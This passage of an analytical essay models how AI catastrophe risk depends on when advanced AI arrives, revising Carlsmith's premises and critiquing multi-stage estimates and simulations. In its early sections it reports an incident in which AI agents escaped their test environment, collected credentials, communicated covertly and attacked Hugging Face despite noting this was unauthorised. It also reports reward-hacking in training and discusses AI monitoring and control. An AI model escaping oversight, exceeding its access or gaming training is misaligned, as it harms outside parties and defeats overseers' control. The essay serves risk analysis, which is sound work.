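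*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called this a warning shot, and OpenAI later used the same term. The immediate harm was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of three AI companies that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their control.

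The incident is more directly relevant to the power-seeking argument than an ordinary software failure would be, because some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, though here it occurred on a small scale and was aimed at passing a test.

Kokotajlo also predicted that, if he was wrong about warning shots, people would respond by patching the immediate problem, and AI risk would become a partisan issue on which it was hard to find the truth. OpenAI's first response fits the first part of this prediction well. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed the known hole, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. Within days, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate with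 each other. Another team at OpenAI had noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders dealing with the outage didn't understand what they meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

OpenAI then responded more seriously. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and put much more computing power into monitoring. It also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days, without payment. They concentrated on one week in July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. Their investigation therefore gives an independent view of how the models behaved, but not of whether the new safeguards are good enough.

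The political response has been less partisan than Kokotajlo expected. Sanders, from the left, demanded a pause. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development if necessary, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies in September. Zvi thinks disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about the speed of progress. Still, most of these responses are letters and promises, so it is too early to say that the warning has worked.

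Kokotajlo was wrong about the number of warning shots, but his concern about time still holds. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, institutions will have had between six and eighteen months to respond to the events of July 2026. If it happens in 2050, they will have had more than two decades, and probably further warnings. The deployment estimates left this out. It seems reasonable to raise the three-year estimate from 70% to 75% and lower the twenty-five-year estimate from 60% to 55%. The ten-year estimate can stay at 65%, because Carlsmith already counted on warning shots when he chose it. Larger changes would assume that governments keep acting on a warning for many years, but they might lose interest if nothing worse follows.

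### What a date tells us and what a delay would change

Kokotajlo thinks early arrival would be dangerous both because institutions would be unprepared and because progress would be easy. A delay could help institutions prepare, but it would not make progress harder, since developers could still scale up the same methods once they started again.

The risk depends *causally* on the date if changing the date would change the risk. It depends *evidentially* on the date if the date is evidence about other things that affect the risk. An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose progress in AI is either easy or hard, and the risk of catastrophe is as follows.

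| | Early arrival | Arrival ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is easy | 50% | 45% |
| Progress is hard | 25% | 20% |

Ten extra years lower the risk by five points in either case. Now suppose that easy and hard progress are equally likely at the outset, and that the chance of early arrival is 80% if progress is easy and 20% if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, early arrival then makes it 80% likely that progress is easy, and late arrival makes it 20% likely. The risks are

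- given early arrival: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%
- given late arrival: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25%
- after delaying an arrival that would have been early: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%.

Early arrival is 20 percentage points more dangerous than late arrival, but delaying an early arrival removes only five of those points. The other 15, which are (0.8 − 0.2) × (45% − 20%), remain because progress is 80% likely to be easy if arrival is early and 20% likely if it is late, and a delay doesn't change the 80%.

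A forecaster who was sure of late arrival and becomes sure of early arrival should raise their risk estimate by the full 20 points, from 25% to 45%. If they counted only the lost time, they would stop at 30%. A government considering a ten-year delay should use only the five points due to lost time. If it compared the risks given early and late arrival, it would overestimate the benefit of the delay by a factor of four.

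The gap is this large only because the date is the example's only evidence of how easy progress is. If we already knew that progress was easy, the risk would be 50% for early arrival and 45% for late, and the forecaster and the government would both use the same five-point difference. In late 2026 we have some direct evidence of how easy progress is, because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Learning that AI will arrive in 2027 rather than 2037 should therefore change our minds less than it would have in 2021.

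The estimates for alignment difficulty are based mainly on how much research people could do, so the extra time itself causes most of the difference between the windows. The exception is the chance that AI labour is usable, which rises from 30% in the three-year window to 50% in the ten-year window. Some of that rise reflects better tests, which extra time would provide. But some reflects the expectation that takeoff is slower when AI arrives late, and a delay might not slow takeoff. If a delay left the chance at 30%, the probability that alignment research is unfinished would fall from 68% to 53% over the longer window, rather than to 45%.

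Who will be in charge is harder to classify. Delaying AI by a year would leave the same companies in front, but delaying it by twenty could change which country leads. Forethought's note includes a guess that the chance of the United States rather than China winning the race is 95% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. A long delay could itself cause much of that drop by giving China time to catch up in chips.

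### Whether early arrival means a fast takeoff

The most important evidence an early date might give us is about takeoff. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project measured how much AI speeds up AI research and how long each doubling of that speed-up takes compared with the one before. To isolate one source of acceleration, it considered only improvements in AI's research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets experiments.

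Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 1.2 times as long, as in the newer model's median case, ten doublings take 26 years. Takeoffs in the model are faster than this because computing power also grows and AI gets better at coding.

The ratio was below 0.7 in 17% of all the simulations, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. One reason is that some conditions make automation more powerful both before and after a superhuman coder arrives. Another is that the modellers assumed that coding ability and research taste improve quickly in the same worlds, so this difference partly reflects the modellers' judgement.

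Even if we accept these figures, the fastest kind of takeoff usually doesn't follow early arrival, which supports Carlsmith's third reason, but early arrival does double the chance of such a takeoff. Suppose the disempowerment premise has a probability of 60% in these very fast takeoffs and 36% otherwise. Its average probability is then 40%, Carlsmith's figure, if 17% of takeoffs are very fast, and 44% if 35% are. That increase would raise the total risk by about a tenth. A forecast should use 44% if it assumes early arrival. When judging a delay, we should use 44% both with and without the delay, unless we have reason to think waiting would change the speed of takeoff.

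The modelled shift, from 17% to 35%, is much smaller than the shift from 20% to 80% in the example about easy and hard progress. The comparison isn't exact, because the 17% includes both early and late simulations. But it suggests that an early date is weaker evidence of a fast takeoff than Kokotajlo's 2021 argument required.

Kokotajlo has become less sure of the link, writing in the December 2025 post that he was "not sure that's correct" about the model's correlation. Part of him thought takeoff should be extremely fast if AI arrives *late*, because the world would have vast computing power by then. The methods that first crossed the threshold might also be wasteful, so developers could make large gains by improving them.

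In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its model to include the time it takes to train an AI system before software improvements have any effect, and found that this made very fast takeoffs less likely. People outside the group often treat the two questions separately. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect general intelligence soon but a long wait before it transforms the world.

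### Reasons an early arrival might be safer

Kokotajlo's point about accumulated computing power resembles an argument that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in 2023. In the essay reproduced as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He expected short timelines to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but that developers aren't yet using for AI. Developers who found the right method could use a large overhang to immediately train bigger systems or run many more copies, but with a small one they would have to wait for new chips.

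By February 2026 Altman expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. His change of mind means the combination he called safest is less likely than he had hoped. It doesn't refute the argument, because takeoff might have been even faster if AI had arrived later.

The argument also covers only hardware overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that the largest and most quickly used overhang is in software, meaning how much more developers could get from the same chips with better algorithms. An early system could leave plenty of room for such gains. In the same model, if spending on AI is still rising when takeoff begins, as it probably would be on short timelines, more spending makes takeoff considerably faster. If spending has already reached its limit,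 investing earlier doesn't change the maximum speed. So even if fewer chips would be idle in 2027 than in 2045, takeoff wouldn't necessarily be slower.

A better argument for early arrival starts from Forethought's suggestion that current training methods may be unusually safe, because models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so come to understand human values in detail. It should be easier to train such a model to act on those values than to instil them in a system that had learned only by winning games like StarCraft. Superintelligence is more likely to come from current methods if it arrives soon. If this is right, Kokotajlo conceded too much when he said that the date has no bearing on whether systems try to deceive us, since early systems might be more honest than later ones trained by different methods.

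The success of training on stories about well-behaved AIs supports this argument, but the July incident shows its limits. Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. Models can understand what people want without acting on it. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model, and that the training went on to reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and the successful ones become more likely. Developers have greatly increased their use of this method since 2024. The more it shapes a model's behaviour, the less we can rely on what the model learned from human writing, even if AI arrives very soon.

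Even if the argument is right, it doesn't follow that we should hurry. Suppose we reverse the earlier example, so that easy progress comes from safer methods. The risk is now 25% if progress is easy and 50% if it is hard, and ten extra years again lower each figure by five points. Early arrival then carries a risk of 30% and late arrival 40%, but delaying an early arrival lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. Delay would raise the risk only if developers used the time to switch to more dangerous methods and the switch added more than five points.

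Early arrival may also mean fewer rivals, since the number of capable developers will probably grow with time. Altman thought short timelines would make coordination easier. Forethought adds that many AI safety researchers now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, which makes those companies more likely to adopt new safety methods. Researchers could lose this influence if governments took over AI projects or the lead moved to China.

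The events of 2026 give this argument only moderate support. Zvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the companies closest to automating AI research say they are unprepared for what follows, yet feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed. He thought the danger had become so great that each company would do better to stop regardless of what the others did, and that one company stopping would make it easier for the rest. If he is right, having few rivals matters less than whether any of them is willing to stop first. OpenAI did slow some of its work in August, but Altman still intended to release its next major model soon. Anthropic's training delay in November is more encouraging, though only one company chose it.

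Despite the advantages of current methods, Forethought considers it quite likely that the risk of AI takeover is higher on short timelines. One main reason is that more years would bring more money and researchers to the problem, and more knowledge in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity. The other is takeoff speed. The most promising ways to prevent a takeover use trusted, weaker AI systems to train, monitor and contain stronger ones. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted systems may fall too far behind to notice what the stronger ones are doing.

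Forethought calls its note rough and says its confidence is low, but its overall judgement seems right. The extra money, researchers and knowledge would help whether takeoff was fast or slow. But the advantage of human-like training depends on developers keeping a training method they are already changing, and that of having few rivals depends on those rivals agreeing to slow down. Takeoff speed deserves less weight than Forethought gives it, because the evidence linking it to the date is weak. A fast takeoff would still be especially dangerous for plans that use AI to align AI, because the trusted model might be several generations behind, whereas the Sonnet 5 experiment paired models of similar ability.

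## Combining the estimates and checking the result

To get a total risk from estimates for separate dates, we calculate the risk for each period in which the systems might arrive, weight it by the chance of arrival in that period, and add up the results:

total risk = *K* × the sum, over each period *t*, of P(arrival in *t*) × P(3 | arrival in *t*, 2) × P(4 | arrival in *t*, 2, 3).

*K* is the product of the probabilities for incentives, disempowerment and catastrophe. With Carlsmith's figures, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.304. Taking *K* outside the sum assumes that none of the three probabilities depends on the date. If one does, it belongs inside the sum.

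### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's 65% for arrival by 2070, 40% for alignment difficulty and 65% for deployment.

| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Alignment difficulty | Deployment, given alignment difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 15% | 60% | 80% | 7.2% |
| 2035–2050 | 25% | 40% | 62% | 6.2% |
| 2050–2070 | 25% | 28% | 50% | 3.5% |

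The products add up to 16.9%, and multiplying by 0.304 gives Carlsmith's total of 5.1%.

If new evidence moves the chances of arrival to 70%, 20% and 5%, the capability premise rises from 65% to 95%. Changing only that premise gives a total of 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.304 = 7.5%. But most of the arrivals are now in the most dangerous period, so the products become 33.6%, 5.0% and 0.7%. Multiplying their sum, 39.3%, by 0.304 gives a total of 11.9%.

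The gap is larger if the risk depends more steeply on the date. For example, alignment difficulty could be 90%, 35% and 15% in the three periods, and deployment 85%, 50% and 28%. These numbers also fit Carlsmith's averages, so we can't use his report to choose between the two sets.

| | Gentle dependence | Steep dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| New dates, changing only the capability premise | 7.5% | 7.5% |
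| New dates, full calculation | 11.9% | 17.4% |

Keeping the old averages after the dates have changed is the more serious of two possible errors. In the steep case, it makes the reader's answer less than half of what it should be.

The other error is to average the deployment premise over arrival dates and ignore that it is conditional on alignment difficulty. In the gentle case with the original dates, weighting deployment only by the chance of arrival gives 62% instead of 65%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 4.9%. In the steep case, it gives 50% and a total of 3.9%. The error matters less when most arrivals fall in a single period, because there is less to average. With the new dates, it lowers the gentle total from 11.9% to 11.7% and the steep total from 17.4% to 16.1%.

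### A total for current dates

A period that runs to 2035 is too wide now that so much of the probability falls before 2030. The estimates for research windows of three, ten and twenty-five years are more useful, but they need to be weighted.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues explain that Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The group now expects automation much sooner than it did then, so his lower figures for coding can serve as a fairly cautious guess for the automation of all AI research. Both sets of figures assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

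| Window | Chance of arrival | Alignment difficulty | Deployment | Catastrophe, given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (before 2030) | 60% | 54% | 75% | 12.3% |
| 10 years (2030–2034) | 20% | 36% | 65% | 7.1% |
| 25 years (2035 or later) | 20% | 20% | 55% | 3.3% |

The weighted total is 9.5%. Treating arrival as certain and keeping Carlsmith's averages would give 7.9%. The difference is modest because some of the new estimates for alignment difficulty are lower than his, so their average over the three windows is 44%, not far above his 40%.

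Two of the other premises also need adjusting. Carlsmith gave strong incentives only 80%, because he thought collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without any system that plans and understands its situation. Companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so this premise should be close to 100%, which raises the total to 11.8%. Increasing the disempowerment premise from 40% to 44% for arrivals before 2030, to allow for a higher chance of a very fast takeoff, brings the total to 12.8%. Both changes apply Carlsmith's figures to a more capable system than he had in mind, and disempowerment may well be more likely with an AI that can do all AI research.

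Estimates by date are easy to revise when forecasts change. Forecasts can change a lot in a few months. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as he and his colleagues reported. After a change like this, we can replace the column of arrival chances and keep the other columns, unless the news that moved the forecast is also evidence about the risk. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is an example of such news, because it is also evidence about takeoff.

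### Lifland's estimates by date

Few people have published risk estimates for each arrival date. Eli Lifland did so in 2022, in reply to a forum question about how the risk varies with timelines.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival | Existential catastrophe from AI, given arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
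| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The weighted total is 50.45%, which matches the 50% that Lifland had started from.

We can update the estimate using the same current dates as before: 60% before 2030, 20% from 2030 to 2034 and 20% later. The first two periods contribute 36 and 11 percentage points to the risk. Later arrivals contribute between 9 and 11, depending on how late they are, so the total is 56–58%. The chance of arrival before 2030 has risen from 9% to 60%, yet the risk has risen by only six to eight points. The calendar years in the table can stay as they are, because alignment research done since 2022 still counts towards an arrival in 2029.

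Risks that start near 50% have less room to grow, so odds give a fairer comparison. Lifland's odds of catastrophe are 1.8 times as high for arrival in 2025–2030 as for arrival after 2060. The odds in the previous table are about four times as high for the three-year window as for the twenty-five-year window.

Lifland's reasons explain why the estimate depends only weakly on the date. The 50% chance of success had three parts. In the first (10 percentage points), alignment turns out to be fairly easy and the date hardly matters. In the second (20 points), researchers solve a hard problem with help from weaker AI systems, and more time probably helps. The third (20 points) also requires governments or companies to slow down, and Lifland was unsure whether a later date would make that easier or harder. A later date might bring more warning shots, but it might also mean that developers who don't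 care about alignment lead the race.

That doubt resembles the argument that there will be more developers at later dates, which is why the deployment estimates fall only from 75% to 55%. The steeper part of the window estimates comes from the model's assumption that alignment research effort grows by 20% a year. A reader who expects the field to stop growing should move towards Lifland's numbers. Lifland described them as a rough translation of intuitions, so they are better evidence that a well-informed forecaster can think the dependence on timelines is weak than that it actually is.

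### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's method worry more about multiplying six probabilities together than about his dates. Carlsmith himself lists three biases. People may not update enough when they imagine the earlier premises as true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that had looked too risky to deploy.

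Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier called these combined problems the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had a 2% chance of winning. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. His chance of passing the last two was 25% by Silver's numbers, but prediction market prices implied 74%.

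A simple model shows what may have gone wrong. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. At the start, the probability of passing any given stage is 50% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%). But the chance of passing all six is 11%, higher than the 2% we get by multiplying the six probabilities together, because a strong candidate is likely to pass them all. After four successes, the chance that he is strong rises to 86%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' figure.

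The arrival date can have the same effect as the candidate's strength. Learning that alignment is hard makes an early arrival more likely, which raises the probability of the deployment premise. An estimator who misses this will make the second of the two errors in the worked example. Stating the date removes this source of correlation, because the estimator no longer has to infer the date from each premise.

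Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning in stages, which goes too far. He singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, added that its best forecasters used this method all the time.

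But carefully using conditional probabilities doesn't guarantee that people will update far enough. One commenter pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. With around thirty steps, it is hard to look for such explanations at each one.

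The same dispute arose again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog broke the danger into five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the ones before.

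Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that saying so is not enough. Harms objected in particular to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, and showed that it can also push an estimate the other way. If we split the next century into a hundred yearly stages and, knowing little about any of them, assign a 99% chance of surviving each one, the chance of catastrophe is 63%.

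Harms also asked what period the first stage covered. The blogger had meant any time until the very distant future. His 30% for the failure of better methods is therefore an average over cases where superintelligence arrives anywhere from next year to centuries from now. A reader who agrees with all his numbers but expects superintelligence by 2030 shouldn't accept the 2.6%, since researchers would have very little time to find those methods.

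### Fewer premises and direct estimates

One way to check for these biases is to divide the argument into fewer premises. Carlsmith's version with three premises gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He also restated the argument in terms of how things go well and got the same answer. Neither result is very reassuring, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent across all the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

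A more useful check merges alignment difficulty and deployment into one question for each date. If AI research becomes fully automated before 2030, and there are strong incentives to use the systems, how likely are misaligned systems to do over a trillion dollars of damage in the way the premises describe? The estimates for that window imply 41%, compared with 23% for the ten-year window and 11% for the twenty-five-year one. Someone who finds 41% absurd should revise one of the two estimates that produce it. Asking a single question also rules out averaging the deployment premise incorrectly. But as Carlsmith points out, using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

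We can also estimate the whole risk directly for a given arrival date. Kokotajlo gives 50% for arrival by 2035, and Lifland's table has 60% for 2025–2030. Both are far above the 12.3% in the table for current dates. Even if the alignment difficulty and deployment premises were both certain, the risk given arrival would be only 30% with Carlsmith's other figures, or 38% if strong incentives were certain too. Anyone whose direct estimate is 50% must therefore also disagree with Carlsmith about disempowerment, whatever they think about dates.

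Direct estimates can also show that one person's estimates conflict. When Kokotajlo reviewed Carlsmith's report, his six probabilities multiplied to 44%, but he gave an overall risk of 65%. Some of the difference may come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and some from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities, which Yudkowsky describes. Lifland's estimates agree better. Lifland's review of the same report gave a 35–40% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that APS systems would arrive by then, which implies a risk of roughly 54–62% given arrival. The table by date gives 54% for arrivals before 2060.

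A direct estimate isn't automatically better than the product of the premise probabilities. If the direct estimate is higher, the person may have set the probabilities of individual premises too low, or may not have considered how many things have to go wrong. They can find out which by looking for a premise whose probability they would be willing to change.

### Whether dates explain the disagreements

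Carlsmith's reviewers gave total probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. If timelines were the main cause of this spread, it should shrink once we assume that the systems arrive. The last column below makes that assumption by leaving out each person's timelines estimate and multiplying the other five probabilities, including those for incentives and catastrophe, which the table doesn't show.

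| Reviewer | Arrival by 2070 | Alignment difficulty | Deployment | Disempowerment | Catastrophe, given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 6% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 8% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 15% |
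| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00003% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 57% |

The spread remains almost as wide. Apart from Thorstad, the reviewers in the table who think arrival is more likely tend to see more risk after it, as we would expect if early arrival is dangerous. But there are other exceptions. The philosopher David Wallace gave arrival only 10%, yet his next four probabilities imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if the systems do arrive. An anonymous reviewer gave arrival 90% but catastrophe only about 2%. The pattern could also arise because people who worry about AI in general give higher numbers to every premise.

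The first column is a poor measure of timelines because it gives only the chance of arrival by 2070. Two people who both say 75% could expect very different dates. Kokotajlo's median, for example, was 2030, which can't be inferred from his 77%.

Kokotajlo's disagreement with Carlsmith gives a better test. Given arrival, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk is about seven times as high as Carlsmith's. His figures for alignment difficulty and deployment account for a factor of 2.6, and the other three premises for a factor of 2.8. In the worked example, moving every arrival to the earliest period raises the product of alignment difficulty and deployment by a factor of 1.8 if they depend gently on the arrival date and 2.9 if they depend steeply on it. Dates could therefore explain most or all of the factor of 2.6. They could explain the factor of 2.8 only if early arrival also made disempowerment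 much more likely. Kokotajlo argued that it would as part of his case about fast takeoff, but the later evidence supports a much smaller increase.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. By May 2023, their median estimates for the first three premises were higher than Carlsmith's: 80% for capability, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. Their estimates for the last three were much lower than his, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

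Timelines can't explain this difference, because the superforecasters thought arrival by 2070 was more likely than Carlsmith did. They mostly expected people to prevent serious damage or stop it from spreading. Part of the difference also comes from the superforecasters' 40% probability that the loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe, which more than halves their total. Carlsmith remarks that this is largely an ethical question.

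The superforecasters' estimates show how much a deadline can matter. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, given that AGI arrives by 2070. They also gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and an 80% chance that AGI arrives by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a 1.3% risk by 2070 if AGI arrives. The questions used different definitions, but some of the increase probably comes from allowing another 130 years.

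### Simulations that lose the correlations

Some people draw a number for each premise from a range instead of choosing one, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. Carlsmith tried this and got a narrower range than he did by setting every premise low and then every premise high, but he warned that sampling missed some of the correlations.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates used such a simulation to forecast AI risk. Bates asked 42 people for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation drew one person's answer at random for each question separately, then multiplied the answers. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

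Bates's 1.6% is so low partly because it is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of the runs was 9.6%. If half the runs gave a risk of 50% and half gave 0.1%, the ordinary mean would be 25% and the geometric mean of odds 3%. People disagree about which is better for combining experts' opinions, but the rules of probability require the ordinary weighted mean when combining estimates for different arrival dates.

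The simulation also mixes different people's answers, which removes any correlation between the premises. A reader of the essay gave an extreme example in which one forecaster gives 10% to each of six premises and another gives 99% to each. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average to 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two forecasters' answers at random for each premise, the average answer is 54.5%, but the average product is only 2.6%. Nearly all runs include at least one 10%, which is enough to make the product small.

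Bates checked how much mixing different people's answers affected the survey result by multiplying each person's own answers together instead. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, so mixing the answers had lowered the estimated risk by almost half.

Whether to keep the links between each person's answers depends on what causes them. If some people give every premise a high number because they are pessimistic, mixing answers from different people may cancel out a bias. But if they give high numbers because they expect advanced AI to arrive early, mixing combines one person's view of 2030 with another's view of 2060. A simulation can avoid this by first drawing an arrival date and then drawing the other answers from estimates for that date.

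Bates included dates in a later model, in which researchers may solve alignment before an AI causes a catastrophe, and an unrelated disaster may come before either. This lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. In the model, the risk if AI arrives in 2070 is about half the risk if it had arrived in 2024, a stronger dependence on timing than in Lifland's table.

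However, the model still draws the dates for catastrophe and alignment independently, so they can come from different people. Suppose one person expects catastrophe in 2040 and a solution to alignment in 2050, and another expects them in 2080 and 2090. Both expect the solution to come too late. But a quarter of the random draws combine the first person's 2050 with the second person's 2080, so alignment comes first in those runs. Some of the reduction from 9.8% to 6.7% could therefore come from the sampling, although some people in the survey did expect alignment to come first.

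### Separate numbers for premises that depend on each other

These problems arise when someone drops a condition or assumes a different date for it in each premise. None of them shows that the premises depend on each other too closely to have separate probabilities.

Thorstad's unconditional restatement removes the conditions from all the premises. If we take each premise to be true only when the earlier ones are, its probability is the product of the conditional estimates up to that point, so the figure for the last premise, 5.1%, is already the answer. Multiplying all six figures would give 0.003%, because the chance of arrival would be counted six times. The restatement also leaves no place to enter a date, since we can't ask how hard alignment would be *given* arrival in 2030 if the premise doesn't mention arrival.

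The alignment and deployment premises can remain correlated even for a fixed arrival date. For example, incompetent developers might be both worse at alignment and more likely to deploy recklessly. The formula allows for this because it conditions the deployment premise on alignment difficulty as well as on the date. Estimating the two premises separately for 2030, as if only the date connected them, would be a mistake.

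The periods also have to be short enough for the risk to be roughly constant within each one, because a single figure for a long period averages different risks. The estimated risk is 12.3% for a three-year window and 7.1% for a ten-year window, so a reader who used one figure for all arrivals in the next ten years would have to change it whenever the forecast moved within that decade. Three periods are enough for a rough estimate, as long as the shortest ones cover the years when arrival is most likely.

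## Estimating what a delay would buy

The estimates for each date suggest that the risk falls as AI arrives later, so companies and governments might want to delay it. How much that would help depends on how far the delay holds back the frontier (the most capable AI anyone has built), what research people do in the extra time, and whether rivals then feel more or less pressure to deploy.

Suppose three companies would fully automate AI research in January, March and June of the same year. If the first company loses six weeks, full automation arrives six weeks later. If it loses a year, full automation is delayed only until March, when the second company achieves it. If only the second company pauses, full automation still arrives in January. A company that slows down alone can therefore delay full automation by no more than its lead over the next company.

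### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly to give prevention time to keep up.

Two things had convinced Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is not far short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's deployment premise.

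Amodei thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. Models at that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and used it for alignment.

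His plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace, and democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone.

### What Anthropic did in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. No incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with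 its safety progress by January.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.

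A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the delay was real, wondering if Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would invite whistleblowing. That makes deception unlikely, but even a genuine pause could set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

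### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project's estimate is much lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. The group got this figure from its model of AI progress, assuming that Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

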